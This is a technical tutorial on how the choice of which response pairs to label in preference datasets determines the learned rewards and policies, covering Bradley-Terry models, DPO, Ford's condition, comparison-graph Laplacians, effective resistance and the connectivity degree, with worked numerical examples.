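# Choosing Which Responses to Compare in Preference Datasets for Language Models

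## What does it mean for comparisons to pin down a policy?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The user's text is the prompt, a complete reply is a response, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to responses, given a prompt. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of existing text, and usually then to imitate good replies. They then adjust the policy through preference training, which uses judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Each judgement is called a preference label.

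Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from several models. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the second answer won. The label records only which answer won, not how much better it was or how either would have fared against a third. Labels take this form largely because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues note. Lambert (2026) writes in a textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that most of the popular datasets for one common training method now use a strong model rather than a person to pick the winner.

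A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and developers pay for labels on only a few pairs of them. Whether those few labels determine the policy depends on how labels, rewards and policies are related.

### From labels to rewards

A reward is a number standing for how good a response is for its prompt. Nobody observes rewards directly. Researchers infer them from labels, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

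P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference. B has a 50% chance of winning if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The formula can also be inverted. If B wins a share p of a very large number of comparisons, its reward is higher by log(p/(1 − p)). A narrow majority implies a small gap, so many labels on the same pair give information about the gap's size, although a single label gives none.

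Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using labels, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of a prompt and response, by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### From rewards to a policy

Chasing the reward alone would be risky. The reward model has errors, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point can end up exploiting them. Developers therefore penalise departure from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

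(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference.

The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

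π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, we get β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

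The optimal policy π* is thus the reference policy reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability relative to the other is e (about 2.72) times what it was under the reference policy. When r reflects people's true preferences over all responses, π* is the intended policy, the one preference training is supposed to reach.

Rafailov and colleagues then turned the solution round to get a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z is hopeless in practice, since it runs over every possible response, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

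r(B) − r(A) = β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))

DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly to maximize the probability of the observed labels. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses during training. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons of the two methods, but that developers of leading models still use it and its relatives extensively because they are simple.

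### Which differences matter

Suppose we add 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt. The differences between rewards stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives every label the same probability as before. In the solution for π*, each term and Z grow by the same factor, exp(10/β), which cancels and leaves the policy unchanged. The labels therefore can't reveal the added constant, but we don't need to know it to find the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the label probabilities nor the policy.

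The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a piece of code's. This doesn't affect the policy, because its probabilities add up to 1 separately for each prompt. The policy does depend on every reward difference within a prompt. For n responses, all of these differences can be calculated from n − 1 of them, the differences between any one response's reward and each of the others.

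The comparison graph shows which of those differences the data give information about. It has a point for each response and a link between two responses if someone has judged that pair. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) start from the graph of all possible pairs and ask how to spread a limited number of labels over its links. Four responses have six possible pairs, and sixteen have 120. Rafailov and colleagues could use all six pairs for each prompt in an experiment on film reviews, where an automatic classifier supplied the labels. Not every link is necessary, because differences add up along a chain. Labels on A against B and on B against C also determine the difference between A and C. Roughly speaking, the labels determine every difference if the links connect all the responses, directly or through other responses.

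### One comparison among three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let β be 1, and let B's reward be 1 higher than A's. Annotators compare A with B any number of times but never see C, so the graph has one link, between A and B, and C is not connected to either.

B wins 73% of the comparisons, which reveals the difference of 1. The solution above then fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

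π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) × exp(1) ≈ 1.63

Before training, the ratio was 0.6. C has no such equation. Since the constant is free, we can set A's reward to 0 and B's to 1. The weights before dividing by Z are then 0.5 for A, 0.815 for B, and 0.2 × exp(r(C)) for C. If C's reward is −2, its weight is 0.027 out of a total of 1.343, which gives it a probability of 2%. If its reward is +2, its weight is 1.478 out of 2.793, and its probability is 53%.

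| Reward of C, measured from A | A | B | C | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 37% | 61% | 2% | 1.63 |
| 0 | 33% | 54% | 13% | 1.63 |
| +2 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.63 |

All three policies fit the labels perfectly, and so does any other policy with the same ratio, whether C has almost no probability or almost all of it. The short proof above shows that a policy falls short of the optimum by β × KL(π, π*). If C's true reward is +2 and developers end up with the policy in the top row, they lose about 0.65 on the objective. If its true reward is −2 and they end up with the policy in the bottom row, they lose about 1.38, which is more than the gap between A and B.

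In the bottom row, B won its comparisons, yet its probability fell slightly, from 30% to 29%, while A's fell from 50% to 18%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO compares probability ratios with those of the reference policy, so both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the winner. The winner can also remain less likely than the loser. If B had been better by only 0.3, the ratio of B's probability to A's would have risen from 0.6 to 0.81, and A would still have been more likely.

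Training still gives C a probability. A simple policy might have one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Starting from the reference policy, gradient descent on the DPO loss raises B's score by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability ends at about 20%, where it began. This would be the right result if C's reward were halfway between the other two, but no comparison tested that. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of an uncompared response unchanged. That is only approximately true for this simple policy, because C's score stays fixed but its probability shifts slightly as the sum of the exponentials changes.

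Real networks have no separate score for each response, so training on a comparison of A and B can also change C's score. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) includes a small synthetic test of this, with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. The DPO-trained policy gave one response outside the data a probability of 0.23, up from 0.11 in the reference policy. Whether C's score rises or falls depends on the network and the training procedure. The labels on A and B do not constrain the direction, though the network may learn something useful about C from comparisons on other prompts.

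### Identifiable, well estimated, intended

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited labels on the compared pairs would determine it uniquely. In the example, the reward difference between A and B is identifiable, but the reward of C relative to them is not, so neither is the policy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a matching result for reward models. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, training with unlimited data recovers the true chance of each preference, but only for pairs that the comparison distribution includes. The comparison distribution describes how often each pair is compared, whichever response wins.

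Pukdee and colleagues separate the question of whether a quantity is identifiable from the question of how many labels it takes to estimate it. With 100 labels on A against B, the 95% margin of error on the reward difference is about ±0.44, so the ratio of B to A could plausibly lie between 1.05 and 2.5. With 10,000 labels, the range shrinks to between 1.56 and 1.70, but those labels still provide no information about C. A labeling budget can therefore fail because it puts too few labels on each link or because it leaves out a link that the policy depends on, and adding labels to the same pairs fixes only the first problem.

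Even a policy that the labels identify and estimate well may not be the one people intended. The derivation assumed that one reward per response accounts for the labels. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, because it requires a single reward function to represent the aggregated preferences of many people, as RLHF-style methods suppose. Even when a single score fits the labels, it can measure the wrong quantity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses comparisons between single steps in a longer task, and distinguishes the reward of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which includes what it leads to. For any two states that the comparisons connect, the fitted difference in reward equals the true difference in value. For example, if someone prefers the step that picks up a key because the key opens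 a door, the reward fitted to their labels would treat holding keys as good in itself. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of that reward more precise without correcting the mistake.

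## When do comparisons determine the scores, and how precisely?

The simplest way to analyse a comparison graph is to give each response its own score, like a player in a chess tournament. The score estimates the response's reward, and a label on one response affects another's score only through the comparisons that link them. Real reward models share features across responses, which a later section covers. But statisticians have studied separate scores since the 1920s and have precise results on which scores the labels determine and how large the errors are.

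Most of those results concern the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of scores that makes the observed labels most probable. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, calls maximum-likelihood estimation the gold-standard method for the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why the graph must be connected

Labels can't determine how a response or group of responses scores relative to the others if no comparison links them. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, we can add 5 to the scores of both C and D without changing the probability of any label. Each separate part of the graph beyond the first adds one unknown shift of this kind.

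A single link between two parts removes the shift, because score differences add up along any path. So under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores are identifiable (up to the harmless constant) exactly when the graph is connected. However, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that a connected graph doesn't guarantee that a finite set of labels has best-fitting scores.

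### Ford's condition

If two responses to a prompt, A and B, are compared once and B wins, no finite gap between their scores fits best, because a larger gap always fits better. The Bradley-Terry probability of B winning is 95% when B's score is 3 higher than A's and 99.9% when it is 7 higher. If the responses are compared ten times and B wins nine, the best-fitting gap is log 9, or about 2.2, because a larger gap would make A's one win too improbable.

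L. R. Ford published the general rule in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) restate it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Finite estimates exist if and only if, however we split the responses into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

The reason is the same as for two responses. If one group won every comparison across the split, raising all its scores together makes those labels more probable without changing the probabilities of labels within either group, so the fit keeps improving as the scores rise. If each group won at least one comparison across the split, a large enough shift in either direction makes one of those wins very improbable, so the best fit is finite. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent test, in which an arrow runs from each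 winner to the response it beat. Ford's condition holds if there is a path along the arrows from every response to every other.

A prompt with one pair, judged once, always fails Ford's condition. So does a larger graph in which a single label is the only link between two parts. One label per pair can be enough if the labels form a loop. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, then however the responses are split into two groups, each group has a win over the other, and the three estimated scores are equal. If A had beaten C instead, A would have won all its comparisons, and its estimated lead would be infinite. Labels that fit a strict ranking perfectly always fail because the top response has never lost, so finite scores require some wins by lower-ranked responses.

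When the condition fails, parts of the estimate may still be usable. Butler and Whelan sort the pairs by following chains of wins. If chains run both ways between two items, the fitted chance that one beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the item at its winning end has a fitted chance of 1. If no chain runs either way, the fitted chance is arbitrary. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and A to C, once each. The graph is connected, but A's fitted lead over both B and C is infinite, and the labels don't help compare B with C.

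More labels on each pair make failure less likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that on a connected graph the chance of failure tends to zero as the number of labels on every linked pair grows. The number of labels needed depends on how far apart the rewards are. If two rewards differ by 1, ten labels on the pair are unanimous about 4% of the time. If they differ by 3, ten labels are unanimous about 62% of the time, and fifty labels about 9%. As Bong and Rinaldo note, nobody can check the condition until the results are in, so the designer of a dataset can only make it likely.

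### What an infinite gap does to the policy

Preference datasets for language models usually have far fewer than fifty labels per pair. According to *ResponseRank*, large-scale RLHF typically uses each comparison only once. If every response had its own score, nearly all prompts in such datasets would have infinite gaps between scores.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) bases an objection to DPO on this. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by exp(gap/β), so an infinite gap gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the value of β. The penalty for departing from the reference policy then has no effect on that pair.

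This can happen even if people are far from unanimous. In one of their examples, 80% of people prefer the first of two responses. The correct gap is log 4, or 1.39, so with β at 1 the ratio of the two probabilities should quadruple. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favor the better response, in which case the best-fitting policy never produces the other one. More labels on other prompts wouldn't help, as long as each response has its own score.

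Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF may be more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, discouraging extreme rewards during training. The reward model then underfits the labels, and the gaps between its rewards stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Early stopping, which ends training before the scores have moved far, is a partial substitute. This helps because each label affects the scores less as its fitted probability approaches 1, so the gap widens more and more slowly.

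These remedies make the gap finite without measuring it. Suppose we subtract λg²/2 from the log-probability of a single label, where g is the gap and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gap that maximizes the result is 1.6 if λ is 0.1 and 3.4 if λ is 0.01. The size of the gap therefore depends on the developer's choice of λ, since the label determines only which response scores higher.

To remedy this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which changes the objective. The Bradley-Terry model converts a chance p of winning into the reward log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. IPO instead rewards a response by its chance of beating a response from the policy that generated the data, which can't exceed 1. For a pair judged once, the IPO loss is lowest when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is exp(1/(2β)) times its reference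 value, or 1.65 times if β is 1. However, even with perfect data, IPO doesn't generally produce the optimal policy for Bradley-Terry rewards.

Neural networks themselves provide some protection. *ResponseRank* attributes this to smoothness, meaning that a network tends to give similar responses similar rewards and so can't easily push each pair's rewards apart separately.

### The Laplacian

Finite estimates can still be poor, and their quality depends on where the labels are as well as how many there are. The Laplacian is a matrix that records this, with one row and one column for each response. Each diagonal entry is the number of labels that involve the response, and each other entry is minus the number of labels on that pair. With ten labels on A against B and five on B against C, it looks like this:

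| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Let e(A), e(B) and e(C) be the errors in the three scores. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by this list of errors gives

10 × (e(A) − e(B))² + 5 × (e(B) − e(C))²

This adds up the squared errors in the compared score differences, weighted by their labels. The labels constrain a pattern of errors tightly if its total is large, and hardly at all if it is small. If all three errors are equal, the total is zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

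The eigenvalues of the matrix are the totals for certain basic patterns of error. The smallest is always zero, and its pattern is the same error in every score. The second-smallest is the lowest total among patterns whose errors sum to zero and whose squared errors sum to 1, so it describes the pattern that the labels constrain least. In this example it is about 6.3. If the graph were in two separate parts, it would be zero, because shifting all the scores in one part relative to the other would add nothing to the total. If only a few labels joined two large parts, it would be close to zero.

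### Which graphs give small errors

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this matrix to derive how the error depends on the graph. Their results cover the Bradley-Terry model and others in which the chance of winning is a known function of the score difference. Here d is the number of responses, n is the total number of labels, and the Laplacian has every entry divided by n, so that it records each pair's share of the labels.

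Their first result concerns only the pairs that annotators compared. The squared error in the score difference, averaged over those pairs with each weighted by its number of labels, scales as d/n for any comparison graph. The maximum-likelihood estimate achieves this rate, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Roughly, this is because n labels are used to estimate d − 1 unknown differences.

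The graph does affect the error in the scores themselves. Shah and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sum of the d squared errors that scales as d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the scaled matrix. Each label adds 1/n to two diagonal entries, so the diagonal sums to 2, and so do the eigenvalues. One eigenvalue is zero and λ₂ is the smallest of the other d − 1, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(d − 1). The upper bound is therefore never smaller than about d²/n, and a separate lower bound shows that no graph can achieve a better rate. Both results assume a known limit on how large the scores can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because a few labels aren't enough to distinguish a very large gap from an even larger one.

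Shah and colleagues then compare standard graphs, with the labels spread evenly over the links:

| Graph | Pairs compared | Sum of squared errors in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n |
| Expander | Each response with a few others, arranged to avoid bottlenecks | d²/n |
| Complete bipartite | Every response in one group with every response in another | d²/n |
| Star | One central response with each of the others | d²/n |
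| Hypercube | Neighboring corners of a many-dimensional cube | Between d²/n and d² log d/n |
| Two-dimensional lattice | Neighbors on a square grid | Between d²/n and d³/n |
| Path or cycle | Neighbors on a line or ring | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Barbell | Every pair within two equal groups, plus one pair across | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |

All the entries leave out constant factors. Up to those factors, the first four graphs are optimal and the path, cycle and barbell are worse. The bounds don't settle whether the lattice and the hypercube are optimal. On a path, estimating the difference between distant responses requires adding up many noisy comparisons. The barbell has far more links, roughly d²/4, but only one connects its two groups, so nearly all the labels go to pairs within a group. In simulations averaged over 40 runs, the error was lowest for the complete graph and the star and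 highest for the path and the barbell.

The complete graph requires at least d(d − 1)/2 labels, one for each pair, which is 120 for sixteen responses. An expander in which each response is compared with four others has only 32 pairs. Shah and colleagues therefore prefer sparse expanders when labels are few.

### An example with eight responses

When a prompt has few responses, constant factors matter, and we can calculate them. Suppose a prompt has eight equally good responses and we spread 280 labels evenly over the links of a chain, a star or the complete graph. The chain and the star each have seven links, so each link gets 40 labels. The complete graph has 28 links, so each gets 10.

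When a link joins two equally good responses, each wins a label with probability 0.5, so the share p of the link's m labels that one response wins has a variance of 0.25/m. The score difference estimated from this link alone is log(p/(1 − p)), which changes about four times as much as p when p is near 0.5. Its variance is therefore about 16 times as large, or 4/m, which is 0.1 for 40 labels and 0.4 for 10.

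Links combine like resistors in an electrical network, where each link's resistance is the variance of its own estimate. The effective resistance between two responses is the resistance of the whole network between them. Chen shows that the smallest possible variance for an estimated score difference equals this effective resistance, and that the maximum-likelihood estimate comes close to that minimum with enough labels.

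The variances of independent errors add along a path, like resistors in series. The two ends of the chain are seven links apart, so the variance of their score difference is 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. Two outer points of the star are only two links apart, through the center, so the variance of their score difference is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

For resistors in parallel, we add the reciprocals of the resistances, just as statisticians add the precisions of independent estimates to combine them. In the complete graph, any two responses have a direct link with a resistance of 0.4 and six two-link paths, one through each of the other responses, with a resistance of 0.8 each. We can ignore the links among the other six because, by symmetry, those responses are all at the same voltage and no current flows between them. The reciprocals add up to 1/0.4 + 6/0.8 = 10, so the variance is 0.1. With the indirect paths, ten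 labels on each pair are as informative about any one pair as forty labels on that pair alone.

| Graph | Labels per link | Variance, linked pair | Variance, least certain pair | Expected sum of squared errors in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 40 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Star | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Complete | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The variance for a linked pair is the same in all three graphs, as expected from the d/n rule, so the designs differ only in how well they estimate the other pairs. With β = 1, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of two of the policy's probabilities is a factor of 1.9 for any pair in the complete graph, 2.4 for two outer points of the star, and 5.2 for the two ends of the chain.

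How well a star works also depends heavily on which response is at its center. Chen's formula gives each link a weight equal to its number of labels times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 per label for an even match but only 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3. If the central response's reward were 3 below all the others, the variance of the estimated difference between two outer responses would rise from 0.2 to about 1.1. At least one outer response would also have about a two in three chance of winning all 40 of its comparisons, which would violate Ford's condition. A star works well around a response of middling quality, but that response may be hard to identify before any labels are collected.

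### Resistance or eigenvalue?

The second-smallest eigenvalue describes only the worst pattern of error, and an upper bound based on it treats all d − 1 patterns as equally bad. For the chain of eight, this bound is 4.6, while the actual sum of squared errors is 1.05. This is why Chen argues that bounds based on the eigenvalue do not give the correct error rates for general graphs.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already proved that resistance determines how the error scales when every linked pair has many labels. The relative error scales as the square root of the ratio of resistance to labels per link. Their lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on how unequal the items are. A follow-up, *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), determined the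 best achievable rate up to a constant factor. Measured by resistance, the two-dimensional lattice performs about as well as the star, ignoring logarithms. The lattice, which Shah and colleagues couldn't classify, therefore looks close to optimal once labels are plentiful.

We can also use resistance to see how few comparisons we need to add to a chain to estimate the score difference between distant items well. Chen considers items on a line, each compared with every item up to r places away. When r reaches roughly the square root of the number of items, the difference between the two ends is nearly as easy to estimate as the difference between neighbors. For 100 items, that means comparing each with about ten on either side, or about a fifth of all pairs.

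### Without a formula for the win probabilities

All of these calculations use the Bradley-Terry model to fill in the pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens under a weaker assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. The items still have a true ranking, and an item's chance of winning never falls as its opponent gets worse, but there are no scores or formula to determine that chance. Under this assumption, A could beat C anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time.

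Pananjady and colleagues measure the average squared error over the full table of win probabilities. They find that for many graphs this error stays above a fixed positive value, even with unlimited labels and a growing number of items. These graphs include the star, the path, the complete bipartite graph and the barbell. All four are connected, so unlimited labels would determine every score under the Bradley-Terry model.

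The star shows why. Suppose every better item beats every worse one with certainty, and the center item is the worst, so every outer item always beats it. If we reverse the order of the outer items, the results on all the links stay the same, but every win probability between two outer items flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. No method can tell the two orders apart or do better than guessing between them. For a star of eight items, the proof shows that any method has an average squared error of at least 0.16 in the worst case. Ignoring the labels and predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.22.

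The same argument applies to any graph with a large set of items that have no links among them, such as the path and the complete bipartite graph. A variant applies to the barbell, where labels within the two groups can't determine which group ranks higher, and one link between the groups adds almost no information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the outer items of a star would win different shares of their comparisons with the center, and those shares would place them on a common scale. Without the model's formula, the shares don't determine how two outer items compare. The efficiency of a sparse graph therefore depends on the formula being about right. A complete graph depends on it much less, because it has labels on every pair.

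These are worst cases, in which the items occupy the least helpful positions in the graph. Pananjady and colleagues also study an average case, in which items are assigned to positions at random. For the special case where the better item in every pair wins with the same probability, a simple method ranks the items by the share of their comparisons that they won, then estimates that probability. The bound on its error is proportional to the average, over all items, of 1 divided by the square root of the number of opponents, so the error shrinks to zero if nearly every item has more and more opponents as the number of items grows. Under strong stochastic transitivity in general, they prove the same rate for a more elaborate method that uses two independent random assignments, though one assignment did about as well in their simulations.

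Random placement helps even when the items are split into two groups with no comparisons between them, provided every pair within each group is compared. Each group is a random sample of all the items, so an item that ranks near the top of its group is probably near the top overall. The star, path and cycle are still inadequate, because the average item has only about two opponents, however many items there are.

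The guarantee applies as the number of items grows, but in preference data a prompt may have only eight or sixteen responses. It also requires the placement to be random. If one group of responses came from a strong model and the other from a weak one, and annotators compared responses only within each group, the best response in the weak group could be worse than everything in the strong group, and there would be no way to tell from the labels.

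## How do comparisons on one prompt inform another?

The results on estimating a separate score for each item apply much better to a model leaderboard than to a preference dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N labels. In one of the paper's experiments, N was about 80,000, so N log N was about 900,000, but there were only 40,000 labels.

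The comparison graph of such a dataset consists of thousands of separate pairs, with no path from one prompt to another. Every pair fails Ford's condition. Yet in an experiment described below, reward models trained on 10,000 pairs ordered 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly, so the information about each response must come largely from comparisons of other responses.

### Shared features

A reward model computes a response's score from features of the prompt and response, rather than storing a score for each response, so it can score responses that were never compared. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in 1973. For language models, the features are usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent a text.

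In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the same weights apply to every prompt. Suppose the features are correctness and brevity, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. On one prompt, the two responses are equally brief but differ by 1 in correctness, so we can estimate w₁ from labels comparing them. On a second prompt, one response is better by 1 on both features, so the labels give an estimate of w₁ + w₂. On a third prompt, the two responses differ only in brevity, by 1, and nobody has compared them. We can still estimate their difference in reward, w₂, by subtracting the first estimate from the second.

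If the responses are closely matched and each of the first two prompts has 100 labels, each estimate has a variance of about 4/100, or 0.04. The estimate for the third prompt then has a variance of 0.08. Annotators would need to label the third pair itself about 50 times to get the same variance.

For rewards of this kind, the covariance matrix of the feature differences takes the place of the Laplacian. To build it, we list the feature differences for each comparison, multiply every entry in the list by every other entry and by itself, and average the products over all comparisons. In the example, with equal numbers of labels on the first two prompts, this gives:

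| | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with the Laplacian, the smallest eigenvalue that isn't zero by construction, here 0.19, corresponds to the combination of errors that the labels constrain least, but these are now errors in the weights. If all the labels were on the first prompt, this eigenvalue would be zero, because the labels would provide no information about brevity. The Laplacian is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The covariance matrix is then the Laplacian divided by the number of labels.

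The labels can determine all the weights without connecting all the responses. The feature differences between compared responses only need to point in as many independent directions as there are features. An embedding has thousands of features, but that number doesn't grow as developers add prompts and responses. The condition fails if two features always vary together in the comparisons, a problem that a later section covers.

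Sun and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, using only that response's embedding and not the competing response. They then use the classifier's output as the reward. In simulations, this generally worked better than a Bradley-Terry reward model, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because the classifier ignores the links in the comparison graph, its performance strongly suggests that shared features carried most of the information.

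Most reward models are neural networks, whose rewards are not weighted sums of fixed features. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, a suitable network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. But the guaranteed rate is slow for large embeddings, because the main term of their bound shrinks as a power of the number of labels, with an exponent that approaches zero as the embedding grows. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers and a reward function with two bounded derivatives, ten times as many labels reduce this term by less than half a percent. Real reward models improve much faster, presumably because people's preferences depend on relatively few directions in the embedding. The theorem doesn't assume this, so it doesn't explain why 40,000 labels are enough to be useful.

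Sharing features also makes missing labels harder to notice. Separate scores leave an obvious gap in the graph where labels are missing, but a reward model with shared features gives a definite score to every response, including those unlike anything in the data. That score is only as good as the assumption that the same features matter in the same way.

### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure that covers both cases, the connectivity degree. It depends on the comparison distribution, on the class of reward models that training can choose from, and on the responses that the reward model will have to score at test time. Take any two reward models f and g from the class and calculate

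(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training comparisons) / (variance of f − g over test responses)

Here Δf is the margin f gives a pair, the difference between its rewards for the two responses. The denominator computes the variance among responses to the same prompt, then averages it over prompts. The numerator measures how much the two models disagree about the pairs in the training data, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the test responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest value this ratio can take for any f and g in the class. If it is zero, two reward models can agree (almost) perfectly on every training comparison and still rank the test responses differently.

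For a single prompt whose m responses have separate scores and are equally likely at test time, the connectivity degree is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the scaled Laplacian. For the eight responses in the previous section, it is 2.29 for the complete graph, 1.14 for the star and 0.17 for the chain. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of feature differences, after transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 among the test responses. If the correctness and brevity features already met that condition, the connectivity degree in the example above would be 0.19.

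Making a class of reward models more flexible cannot raise its connectivity degree, because the larger class contains more pairs of models that might disagree. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating it for linear rewards, where this is easy. If the degree is low for linear rewards, it will be at least as low for any richer class that includes them.

Their main theorem turns the connectivity degree into a guarantee about accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The proof has three steps:

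1. A pair keeps its correct order if the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin.
2. The average squared error in the test margins is at most the average squared error in the training margins, times a constant, divided by the connectivity degree.
3. If the average squared error is E, the share of pairs with an error of k or more can't exceed E/k².

Together these give, with high probability and for any k above zero,

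accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity degree)

C falls as the number of labels grows and rises with the flexibility of the class. The formula assumes that the true reward belongs to the class.

For example, suppose 90% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 0.5, and the average squared error in the test margins is at most 0.04. At most 0.04/0.5², or 16%, of the pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more, so the reward model orders at least 74% correctly. If the connectivity degree were half as large, the limit on the average squared error would double to 0.08, and the guarantee would fall to 58%.

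Large margins help in this formula, but they have a drawback that enters through C. One factor in C grows from about 10 to about 400 as the largest permitted reward rises from 1 to 3, which reflects the same problem of near-unanimous labels discussed earlier.

### Tests on artificial data

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with 16 random items that served as both prompts and responses. A small neural network defined the true rewards, which lay between −1 and 1, and the researchers trained a second network of the same design on simulated labels.

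To test the effect of margins, they replaced the rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised the smallest margin to 0.125. When labels were few, accuracy improved substantially, most of all on the pairs whose rewards had been closest. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

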